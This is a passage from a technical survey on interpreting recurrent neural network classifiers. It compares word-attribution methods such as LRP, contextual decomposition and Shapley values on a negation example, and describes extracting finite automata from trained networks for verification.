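The index i runs over the components of the word vectors, and a word's score is the sum over its components. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the slope for "not" is −0.2 − 1.8α, which averages −1.1, and the slope for "good" is 1 − 1.8α, which averages +0.1. These averages equal the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ on other functions. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but the choice of baseline is still an open question. For text it could be a zero vector, a padding symbol or a row of full stops. The points between the baseline and the input are blended word vectors that the network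 was never trained on.

The original paper, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), justified the method by listing properties that any attribution should have. Other researchers found counterexamples to its claims that the method was unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness under other sets of properties. These results don't help explain how a network handles "not good", and the original paper acknowledges in its conclusion that it addresses neither the interactions between features nor the logic that the network uses.

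### Dividing up the network's own computation

Instead of changing the text, one can trace the output back through the calculation that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class and hands it down, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. If a unit j computed its value as z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, each lower unit i receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

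R_i = Σ_j [ z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. LSTMs and GRUs also multiply signals by gates, which this formula doesn't cover. For these products, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed assigning all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already determined how much of the signal gets through, and so how much relevance arrives at the product.

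LRP removes no words and holds the gates fixed at their values for this text, so a word gets no credit for how it affects other words through the gates. Unit 1150 in the language model of Lakretz and colleagues preserves the plural of "boys" by acting on gates, so LRP would give it no credit for that either.

Contextual decomposition is closer to the way an LSTM combines words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) designed it specifically for LSTMs in *Beyond Word Importance*. The user chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into h_t = β_t + γ_t, where β_t comes from the phrase alone and γ_t includes everything that involves other words. It splits the cell state c_t the same way.

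Two operations in the LSTM stand in the way of such a split. One is the squashing function, since tanh(y_1 + y_2) isn't tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_2). Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the terms could arrive, as in a Shapley value, so that y_1 gets

L(y_1) = ½ [ tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2) ]

The network multiplies each gate by its content. Once both are written as sums, their product expands into many small terms. The method adds products of two phrase terms to β, and products of a phrase term and an outside term to γ. After the last word, applying the output layer's weights to β_T gives the phrase's score. The other words stay in the text, but their interactions with the phrase don't count towards its score. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, points out that it only approximately divides credit between a phrase and its interactions.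 *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a different decomposition that also scores phrases, for GRUs and networks that read in both directions.

Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase measures how the parts interact. On the negation example, the outputs alone give −1 − (−0.2) − 1 = −1.8 for "not good" and 1 − (−0.2) − (−1) = +2.2 for "not bad". Each interaction is about twice the opinion word's own score with the opposite sign, so adding it roughly reverses that score. Murdoch and colleagues measured interactions this way in a real LSTM trained on the film reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They collected short phrases with a negation near the start, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and found that the interaction scores of negated positive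 and negated negative phrases were clearly separate. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero.

Of the results from these methods, this one comes closest to showing that an LSTM has learned the rule. But the researchers had to know what to look for, and they searched using a list of eleven negation words and human sentiment labels for every phrase. The scores also don't show how far the effect of a "not" extends or what ends it.

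### Tests on LSTMs

When no correct explanation is known, the usual test is to delete the highest-scoring words, which should reduce accuracy the most if the scores are right. Arras and colleagues tried this in 2017 on an LSTM that reads in both directions and sorts film-review sentences into five classes with 46.3% accuracy. In each of 1,849 sentences, they replaced the vectors of up to five words with zeros. On correctly classified sentences, deleting by LRP scores reduced accuracy faster than deleting by the squared gradient. On misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first to see whether the network would then classify the sentences correctly, and the squared gradient did worse than random deletion. Its scores are never negative, so its lowest ones belong to words like "into" and "of", which have little effect either way.

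In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues repeated the test with more methods and added a second test with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two particular numbers in a sequence and ignore the others, and another 50 to subtract the second number from the first. A correct explanation should give all the relevance to those two numbers. In the table, the deletion results are on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a version of occlusion that measures the change in probability scores 100. The occlusion row uses the change in the raw class score instead.

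| Method | Deletion, correctly classified | Deletion, misclassified | Addition: relevance on the two numbers (%) | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 96 | 50 | 99.8 | 25.4 |
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 97 | 49 | 99.95 | 99.3 |
| LRP, gate gets a proportional share | 15 | 11 | 18.1 | 15.0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 | 99.9 | 49.4 |

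Subtraction is the harder case because the network has to track which number came first. Occlusion probably fails there because every training example contained two such numbers, and the network behaves oddly when one is missing. Arras and colleagues suspect that gates close to their limits make contextual decomposition's split inaccurate. LRP with their own rule for gates performs best overall. They treat the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement, and a network with one unit is much simpler than one that processes reviews.

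Murdoch and colleagues used a different criterion, and their own method, contextual decomposition, scored highest. They looked for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and checked whether positive phrases got higher scores than negative ones. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well the scores separated the two groups, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

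Not all of those scores are errors. In "not good", the word "good" lowers the output from −0.2 to −1, so a negative score correctly describes its effect in this text, while a positive score correctly describes the word by itself. The phrase test favours methods that score the word by itself, and deletion favours methods that score its effect in the text.

Deletion tests are also partly circular, because they favor methods that score words by deleting them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes the same problem for transformers. If the test measures the change in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory score best, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a feature. The paper therefore counts how often the predicted class flips as it removes 5% of the tokens at a time.

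*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the results also depend on what replaces the deleted words. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that even the ranking of the methods is highly sensitive to this choice. But in the 2019 test, Arras and colleagues got similar results whether they deleted the words or set their vectors to zero.

### When the methods disagree

People who use attribution methods tend to run several of them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news by topic and compared the 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put less than 10% of these words at the same rank. When rank was ignored, the gradient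 and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. Two random rankings of 44 words would match on about 2% with rank counted and 25% without, so the methods have something in common, but not much.

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of how practitioners settle such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

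In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and three related methods on five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank all the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.43 for an LSTM that reads in both directions and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. For the LSTM, LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well on film reviews (0.65) and poorly on pairs of questions (0.21).

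But Neely and colleagues warn against treating low agreement as a sign that a method is wrong, since several rankings may be equally faithful to the network. In the negation example, gradient times input gives "good" a score of −0.8 in "not good" and integrated gradients gives it +0.1, and both calculations are correct. Agreement doesn't prove much either. Shapley values, integrated gradients and the equally weighted LIME fit all give "not" −1.1 and "good" +0.1, but none of them shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

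Some disagreement between attributions comes from bias, where scores systematically favour certain words or certain positions in the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six methods on two types of classifier and argues that such biases can depend on the method, the type of model and even the random starting point of training.

When a language model writes text, each new word depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written, so anyone computing attributions must also choose which of these to score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a common mistake, the "self-attribution fallacy", in which people treat scores for the model's own earlier words as if they showed the prompt's influence. Recurrent language models raise the same problem because their hidden state combines information from the prompt and the earlier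 words.

### What a score doesn't allow us to infer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

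Suppose a user wants to tell from a score whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer for models where it rises, and the sensitivity the same for models where it falls. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for a rich enough class of models, every rule based only on such scores satisfies

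specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so it can't guarantee anything better than guessing. For any behaviour near the input and any number, they can construct a model that behaves that way near the input and gets that number as its score. They only have to adjust the model further away, where it affects the score but not the answer to the user's question.

The negation example shows the same kind of failure on a small scale. In "not good", the word "good" has a positive Shapley value, yet removing it raises the output from −1 to −0.2. If "not" alone scored 0 instead of −0.2, the Shapley value of "good" would be 0, although removing it would raise the output from −1 to 0.

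The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so attribution methods could work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text, with ten networks for each dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but not on the images. The proof also assumes that features vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. But a word is either present or absent, and running the network once more without it shows the effect of removing it.

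That is close to their general recommendation to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model directly. This can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten features, detecting a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. For "not good", a group score of −1 would be accurate but would give no information about "not bad".

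### From single texts to a wider picture

Much of this criticism concerns conclusions that go beyond the text at hand. An explanation of why a filter rejected someone's review needs to be right only for that review and texts close to it. LRP also needs only two passes through the network, whatever its size, and LIME doesn't require access to the weights.

Word-by-word attributions can be useful in practice. In the experiments of *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. They also greatly improved an untrustworthy text classifier by changing its features. Arras and colleagues used LRP to investigate why their LSTM misclassified "it never fails to engage us". From the scores, it seemed that the LSTM had ignored "never". When they tested the altered phrase "never engages us", it did take "never" into account, so they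 suspect that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" had drowned it out in the original.

Many local scores can also add up to a picture of the whole model. One option is to show the user a small, representative set of explained texts, which *Why Should I Trust You?* proposes under the name SP-LIME. Another is to combine the scores into one number per word. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) starts from anchors, which are sets of words that hold a prediction in place when the other words change. For a word w and a class c, one of its measures is

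G(w, c) = A⁺(w, c) / (A⁺(w, c) + A⁻(w, c))

where A⁺ counts the occurrences of w in texts of class c that belong to an anchor, and A⁻ counts those that don't. One weakness is that a rare word can score as high as a common one: a word that occurs once, in an anchor, gets the maximum of 1.

The more serious loss is context. Arras and colleagues ranked the words of 2,210 test sentences by their LRP scores for "very positive". "Funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous" ranked near the top, and "n't" was among the ten lowest. But in their examples, "n't" and "not" counted towards "very negative" before words like "worth" and "funny", and against it before "waste" and "horrible". A list that ranks each word only once can't show how its effect changes with the words around it.

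In the negation example, we can average each word's Shapley values over four reviews: "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". "Good" gets +0.55, "bad" gets −0.45 and "not" gets −0.1, so "not" looks almost irrelevant even though it reverses the sentiment. If we drop the signs before averaging, "not" gets 1.0 and becomes the most important word, but we can't tell from the score what it does.

Grouping the scores by context before combining them helps. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) grouped them by dialogue act, which is what an utterance does in the conversation. In every setting, the grouped scores did better than a single global list on a test that removes the highest-scoring phrases. In the negation example, the scores should be grouped by the classifier's state before each word, because a word always has the same effect in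 the same state. For a trained network, nobody knows the right groups beforehand, and a collection of texts contains only some of the states in which a word can occur.

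## What does a copy of the whole model add, and why a finite automaton?

If we knew which prefixes a network treats alike, we could work out what each word does after each kind of prefix. People who extract automata try to find these groups of prefixes and make each group a state. The automaton then serves as a global surrogate for the network.

The argument for copying the whole model starts with questions about all inputs. Before using a review classifier, someone may want to know whether it gives a negative label to any review that ends in "but good", whether the new version labels any review differently from the old one, or how "not" affects the label in every context where it can occur.

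Word scores can't answer these questions, even if they are correct. The scores for one review describe the network's outputs on that review and on altered versions of it. They may draw attention to a mistake, which is enough to prove that the network makes such mistakes. But correctly explaining any number of reviews can't rule out such mistakes, because the network may still make one on the next review.

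We can answer them with an automaton because it has finitely many states and a complete list of what each word does in each state. If its outputs also agree with the network's, the answers hold for the network too, though this step is the most open to doubt.

### The reversal rule in one row

In the negation example, the row for Pending contains the whole rule for "not":

| State (score) | "not" | "good" | "bad" | any other word |
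|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending (−0.2) | Pending | Negative | Positive | Pending |

In Pending, the two opinion words swap their usual results and every other word leaves the state unchanged, so only an opinion word ends the reversal. A second "not" therefore has no effect, and "not not good" comes out negative. The Shapley values for "not good" and "not bad" showed none of this. The full table's columns are useful too, since the one for "good" covers every context in which the word can occur.

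### Trees, phrases and hidden Markov models

A surrogate can also be a decision tree. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996, builds one by running the trained network on extra, made-up examples and choosing the tree's tests to match the network's answers. A small tree is easy to follow, but it needs a fixed list of features. If the features are the words that occur in a text, the tree has to give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label, although they have opposite labels in the negation example. If there is a feature for each position, the tree can take account of order, but it has to repeat the rule for "not" at every position and doesn't cover texts longer than some maximum.

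Murdoch and Szlam (2017) extracted phrases from LSTMs instead. They measured how much each word contributed to the output, collected phrases that were consistently important, and built a simple classifier from them. Phrases preserve word order over short distances, and the classifier works on texts of any length. But "not good", "not very good" and "not really very good" each need their own entry, and no finite list of fixed phrases covers every distance between "not" and "good".

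A hidden Markov model (HMM) is closer to an automaton. It moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol from each, so it can represent word order in texts of any length. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) trained one on the hidden states of an LSTM, and also built hybrids in which a small LSTM fills in what the HMM misses. In an HMM, the next state depends on the current state but not on the word just emitted. In the negation example, the next state depends on the word, so an HMM would need extra states to keep track of it. An HMM also gives the probability of a text, not a label.

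Weighted automata include most of these alternatives. An HMM becomes a WFA if the (i, j) entry of the matrix M_σ is the probability that state i emits σ times the probability of moving from i to j. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) also converts decision trees, linear regression models and sums of trees into WFAs without a large increase in size.

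This generality has drawbacks. WFAs can have negative weights, so they can give a string a negative value, which makes no sense as a probability. On data about fuel consumption in trucks, Ayache and colleagues found that their larger automata gave negative values to more than 40% of the test strings. They replaced these values with 10^−30, and the overall fit stayed close, probably because the network gave those strings extremely low probabilities anyway. They also concede that WFAs become hard to read as the number of states grows, since many paths can be active at once.

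### Questions that a search can settle

A computer can search a DFA's table even when it is too long for a person to read. The most basic search checks whether the DFA accepts any text at all, which is called the emptiness problem. We mark the start state, then every state that one word can reach from it, then every state that two words can reach, and so on until we find no new states. If we have marked an accepting state, the words on the path to the first one marked form one of the shortest accepted texts, which has at most n − 1 words for a DFA with n states. Otherwise, the DFA accepts no text of any length.

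To check a property, we write it as a second automaton and run both on the same text. The combined automaton, called the intersection, has one state for each pair of states. Suppose every review that ends in "but good" should get a positive label. Tracking whether a text ends that way takes three states, which form 12 pairs with the four states of the negation example. The search finds a violation after three words, "not but good". The text is odd, but the mistake has the same cause as the one on "not long but good". We could add a third automaton that accepts only plausible word sequences to get a more natural example.

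We can compare two classifiers in the same way. Take a second one whose table differs from the negation example in a single cell, so that any other word leads from Pending back to Start. It reverses "not good" but not "not very good". If we delete absent words, its Shapley values on "not good" and "not bad" are identical to those of the original. The search tells them apart quickly:

1. After at most one word, both classifiers are in the same state.
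2. After two words, there is one new pair. "Not very" leaves the original in Pending and the other in Start, and neither state has a positive label.
3. "Good" then takes the original to Negative and the other to Positive.

So "not very good" is one of the shortest texts on which their labels differ. If the two had been equivalent, the search would have proved it after at most 16 pairs.

We can also add up the values a WFA gives to all texts of a given length. If M is the sum of the transition matrices of all words, the total for length n is start · Mⁿ · end. For example, with the vocabulary "not", "good", "bad" and "the" and the end vector (0, 0, 1, 0), the total is the number of texts that end in Positive. Of the 1,099,511,627,776 texts of 20 words, 366,503,875,925 end in Positive, almost exactly a third. The calculation takes 20 multiplications of a vector by a 4 × 4 matrix.

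WFAs offer only some of the guarantees that DFAs do. An efficient algorithm can decide whether two WFAs with rational weights give every text the same value. But no algorithm can decide in general whether some text gets a value above a given threshold, unless we limit the length of the text.

Questions about recurrent networks can be hard to answer even when the length of the text is limited. Marzouk and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network accepts at least one text of a given length. Their networks use ReLU, max(0, z), in place of tanh and give a yes or no at the end. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether some string differs from every string on a list in at most k positions. Without a length limit, some questions about networks cannot be answered by any algorithm.

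### Explanations of single texts, with a guarantee

Even when an automaton is easy to read, it may not be clear why it makes a particular decision. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives the example of a DFA that accepts "bbbbb". The DFA accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third place, so that one letter is enough. Tracing the word's path through the DFA suggests instead that the first two b's are responsible, since they already lead to an accepting state.

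They therefore look for a minimal set of positions such that the result stays the same whatever symbols we put in the others. For "the plot was not good" in the negation example, that set is "not" and "good". Whatever the first three words are, "not" leads to Pending and "good" then leads to Negative. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this explanation covers 125 trillion texts, and we can verify it by tracing the two words from four starting states. For "not very good", the set includes all three words, because if an opinion word replaced "very", the "not" would apply to that word instead of "good".

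Cuartas Granada and colleagues also define the opposite kind of explanation, a minimal set of positions where changing the symbols can alter the result. In "the plot was not good", changing either "not" or "good" is enough. Their method finds all minimal explanations of both kinds. They prove that for some languages, every minimal explanation involves only a few symbols even though the DFA needs at least 2ⁿ states.

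### When exact Shapley values are feasible

We can compute exact Shapley values for WFAs without going through every subset of words, but this depends on what we put in place of the absent words. Baseline SHAP takes the replacements from one fixed reference text. Interventional SHAP draws them at random without regard to the words that are present, and conditional SHAP draws them given those words.

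In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) proved the first result for WFAs, on conditional SHAP. It requires a distribution in which each word depends only on the one before it, every probability is greater than zero, and an algorithm can compute the probabilities for each position quickly. Marzouk and colleagues added the other two variants and the results for networks. In the table, "polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sizes of the automaton, the alphabet, the text and any HMM involved. Nobody knows a method that fast for the problems marked "hard".

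| Variant of SHAP | Weighted automaton | Recurrent network with ReLU and a yes/no output |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Interventional | Polynomial if an HMM generates the texts | NP-hard, even if the words are independent |
| Conditional | Polynomial under the Markov conditions above; #P-hard for HMMs in general; NP-hard if the distribution is a finite dataset | NP-hard, even if the words are independent |

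The shortcut for WFAs represents each subset of words as a string, with a placeholder for every absent word. One automaton gives each such string its Shapley weight, another gives the probability of the replacement words, and a third checks that a text keeps the original words that are present and uses the replacements for those that are absent. Multiplying these with the WFA and summing over all strings gives the Shapley value. Matrix products compute this sum without listing the subsets.

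The proof for interventional SHAP on networks uses the fact that a text's Shapley values add up to the network's output on that text minus its average output when all the words are filled in at random. If the network rejects the text, its output is 0, so with uniformly random filling the values add up to minus the share of texts of that length that the network accepts. If we could compute the values quickly, we could quickly tell whether that share is zero, which is the emptiness question again.

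These theorems cover the worst case, and the hardness proofs are for ReLU networks, not LSTMs or GRUs. Still, they give some support to the claim that automata are more transparent than networks, which Marzouk and de la Higuera say earlier work had assumed without a formal argument. I think this transparency is modest, because a WFA with 10,000 states has the same property and nobody can read it.

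Exact calculation doesn't fix the problems with the scores either. "Good" still gets +0.1 in "not good". Marzouk and colleagues can also average the scores over all texts of a given length, but this gives one number for each position, not for each word. If the words are independent, the interventional average is zero at every position, because a mixture of two random texts is another random text.

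### Testing, repair and property checking

Some practical uses need only a rough model of the states. In *DeepStellar* (2019), Du, Xie and colleagues recorded a network's hidden states on its training data, reduced them to a few dimensions and divided this space into a grid. Each occupied cell became an abstract state, and they counted how often the network moved from one to another. The result is a Markov chain whose transitions aren't labelled with words, so it can't show what the word "not" does.

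A copy of the whole model can show what a test set has missed. For one speech recogniser, 100 ordinary recordings reached 13.7% of the abstract states that the training data had reached. Adding slightly distorted copies raised this to 26.0%, and adding adversarial recordings, which are altered to make the network fail, raised it to 35.4%. Du and colleagues generated three times more adversarial inputs by using coverage to guide the search for new tests than by testing at random.

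They also used the states to detect adversarial inputs. To check a suspicious recording, they turned the network's transcript back into clear synthetic speech and compared the states that the two recordings passed through. The two paths are usually similar unless the original recording is adversarial, in which case they often differ. This caught 89% of adversarial recordings, and a similar method caught 97% of adversarial images. They didn't test detection on text.

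Depending on the size of the grid, the same speech recogniser had between 26 and 15.8 million abstract states. When two recordings took the model through similar states, their transcripts tended to be similar too. This relation was strongest with about 65,000 states (a correlation of −0.54 between state similarity and transcript difference) and almost disappeared with 15.8 million (−0.06). The best grid by this measure therefore had far too many states for a person to read.

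In *RNNRepair*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021) did work with text, clustering the hidden states and recording which training examples contained a given word in a given state. Their sentiment classifier wrongly labelled "Just noticed who gave that lulz" as negative, changing its label at the last word. No training example had "lulz" in the state the network had reached by then. To repair such errors, they inserted the word into training sentences at that state and retrained the network. The table compares the share of errors this fixed with the share fixed by inserting the word into randomly chosen sentences.

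| Sentences changed per error | Toxic comments: by state | Toxic comments: random | Film reviews: by state | Film reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 65.6% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 21.7% |
| 45 | 81.8% | 61.4% | 65.2% | 60.9% |

The states help, though on film reviews much of the advantage disappears with enough sentences. The results were clearer on images of handwritten digits. To correct errors on 23 images that the network kept getting wrong, Xie and colleagues added 161 training images chosen through the state model. Retraining fixed 50.9% of the errors on average, compared with 18.7% for randomly chosen images and 5.7% for retraining on the original data. They didn't build their model to reproduce the network's outputs, so it isn't a surrogate, but it relies on the same idea that a word's effect depends on the current state.

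Property checking makes fuller use of automata. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) learn an automaton for the inputs on which the network violates a requirement, rather than for the whole network. If this automaton accepts any input, the network certainly violates the requirement, and the automaton describes how. If it accepts none, violations are probably rare, within limits that the user sets in advance. In a single check, 459 random inputs without a violation are enough to be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs violate the requirement, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

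### From the copy back to the network

The obvious objection to global surrogates is that their answers are guaranteed only for the copy. If the copy makes a mistake that the network doesn't, or misses one that the network makes, even a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the network.

How much the copy's inaccuracy matters depends on the answer it gives. When a search finds a text on which the copy breaks a rule, we can run the network on that text. If the network breaks the rule too, we have found a real fault, however poor the copy is elsewhere. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found errors in trained networks with the help of extracted automata. Similarly, when the copies of two networks differ on a text, we can run both networks on it to check whether they differ too.

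When the search finds no text to try, the network may still make mistakes that the copy doesn't. Suppose 3 of 1,000 test reviews end in "but good", and the network mislabels all three while the copy labels them correctly. The copy can still agree with the network on the other 997, a fidelity of 99.7%. Ayache and colleagues found their WFAs remarkably close to the networks on 46 of 48 synthetic datasets, but they measured this on sampled strings, which may include few or none of the kind being asked about.

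Fidelity does give us a bound on how often the network breaks a rule. If the copy never breaks the rule, the network can break it only on texts where the two disagree. By the same calculation as before, if they agreed on 459 fresh reviews, we would be 99% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of reviews. The network would then break the rule on fewer than 1% too, but that could still be almost 10,000 reviews in a million. The bound also doesn't cover reviews from a different source.

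## How is an automaton extracted from a trained network?

Extraction methods differ mainly in how they decide which prefixes the network treats alike. The oldest methods group prefixes whose hidden states lie close together. Later methods compare the network's outputs when the same continuations follow different prefixes.

### Dividing the hidden states into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks of eight units, each with a value between 0 and 1. They cut the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into q^d cells for d units. Eight units and q = 3 give 6,561 cells. Their algorithm visits only the cells that the network actually reaches:

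1. The cell that contains the starting vector h_0 becomes the start state.
2. From h_0, the network reads each symbol of the alphabet in turn. Every resulting hidden state falls into some cell, and the algorithm draws an arrow to it, labelled with the symbol.
3. If the cell is new, it becomes a state, and the hidden state that reached it first represents it from then on. The algorithm then repeats step 2 from there.
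4. The search ends when no arrow leads to a new cell. A state accepts if the output unit is above 0.5.
5. A standard algorithm merges states that no continuation can tell apart.

In their worked example, with two units and q = 3, the search reached six of the nine cells. After merging, the DFA accepted exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

Step 3 is the weak point because a cell may contain hidden states that the network treats differently. Suppose a network implements the negation example with a single unit whose value is the score, from −1 to +1. With q = 3, Start (0) and Pending (−0.2) fall into the same middle cell. Start is the first state found in that cell, so it represents the cell, and "not" becomes an arrow from the cell back to itself. The extracted automaton labels "not good" positive and "not bad" negative. With q = 7, the two states fall into different cells, and the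 automaton captures the negation.

Omlin and Giles therefore ran the extraction with every q from 2 to 10 and took the smallest DFA that classified all the training strings correctly. They tested this selection rule on a language defined by a random ten-state DFA, training 25 networks on each of several training sets. The table gives the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
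|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

The smallest DFA classified long strings more accurately than the network it came from. Omlin and Giles explain that the network's internal version of the automaton becomes less stable as the string grows, whereas a DFA's states can't drift. The DFA's higher accuracy is useful for learning the language, which was their goal, but it also means that the DFA doesn't fully match the network. With 1,000 training strings, their error rates on long strings differ by 4.57 percentage points on average, so they must disagree on at least 4.57% of those strings on average. Anyone who wants to explain the network should therefore choose q by how well the DFA agrees with the network, not with the correct labels.

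### Clustering and the Tomita grammars

The number of cells grows too fast for modern networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method with q = 2 on GRU networks. Even the smallest network had 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. The search was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

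Clustering avoids this because the user sets the number of cells. The most common method, k-means, places K centres among the recorded hidden states and assigns each state to the nearest centre. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how reliable this is on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that have served as a benchmark since the early 1990s. For example, one language contains the strings without "000", and another contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The correct DFA for each language is known, so we can check the extracted automaton against it.

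Wang and colleagues trained ten networks per grammar and clustered the hidden states of each with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. For each cluster and symbol, they counted which cluster the network moved to next and kept only the most frequent destination. They considered an extraction successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly. On average, 75% of the extractions succeeded, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1.

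Many of the failures come from setting K too low. The correct DFA for grammar 3 has five states, so the 20 runs with three or four clusters could not recover it. Even when K is slightly larger, one cluster may cover two states of the true automaton. The same symbol then seems to lead from that cluster to different destinations, and keeping only the most frequent one does not separate the two states. Setting K too high does much less harm, because the final merging step removes redundant states. With K at 8 or more, accuracy was much higher and varied less.

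Extraction also depends on how long the network has trained. For one grammar, Wang and colleagues extracted the correct DFA after only 10 passes through the training data, when the network still made occasional mistakes. They needed 800 passes for the grammar that requires even numbers of both symbols, where changing any single symbol makes a correct string incorrect. Until then, the network itself was stuck at a poor solution.

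Wang and colleagues also wanted to answer Kolen's 1994 objection that in a nonlinear system, tiny differences between two states can grow at every step. Two hidden states in the same cell may therefore separate later, and the extracted automaton would appear to move at random although the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues gave each of the ten networks a different random starting vector and found that, with enough training and a large enough K, the extracted DFAs were still accurate. This result is reassuring about the training but only partly answers Kolen, because they chose the starting vectors before training, so each network could adapt to its own, and they did not follow nearby hidden states through a trained network.

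The type of network turned out to be important. The 2017 experiments used second-order networks, in which the weights multiply products of a hidden unit and an input unit. If each symbol has its own input unit, this amounts to

h_t = g(W_σ h_{t−1})

where g squashes every component to between 0 and 1 and W_σ is a separate matrix for the symbol σ. This looks very much like a weighted automaton with a squashing function added at every step, so it's not surprising that automata are easy to extract from it.

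*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same clustering approach to five types of network: simple recurrent networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and MI-RNNs, which also multiply input and state. Most of them gave good DFAs for the simpler grammars. On the most complex grammars, second-order networks and MI-RNNs succeeded much more often than the others. Extraction may therefore be less reliable in work on text, where people mostly used LSTMs and GRUs.

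There is a theoretical reason to expect clusters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (one that some DFA accepts) must organise its hidden states to match the automaton. But the proof applies only if the network has learned such a language, and we don't know whether a network trained on ordinary text has.

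### Learning an automaton from questions

Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns a DFA through two types of query, without using hidden states. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns. Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the continuation belongs to the language. If two prefixes have the same row, L* provisionally treats them as leading to the same state.

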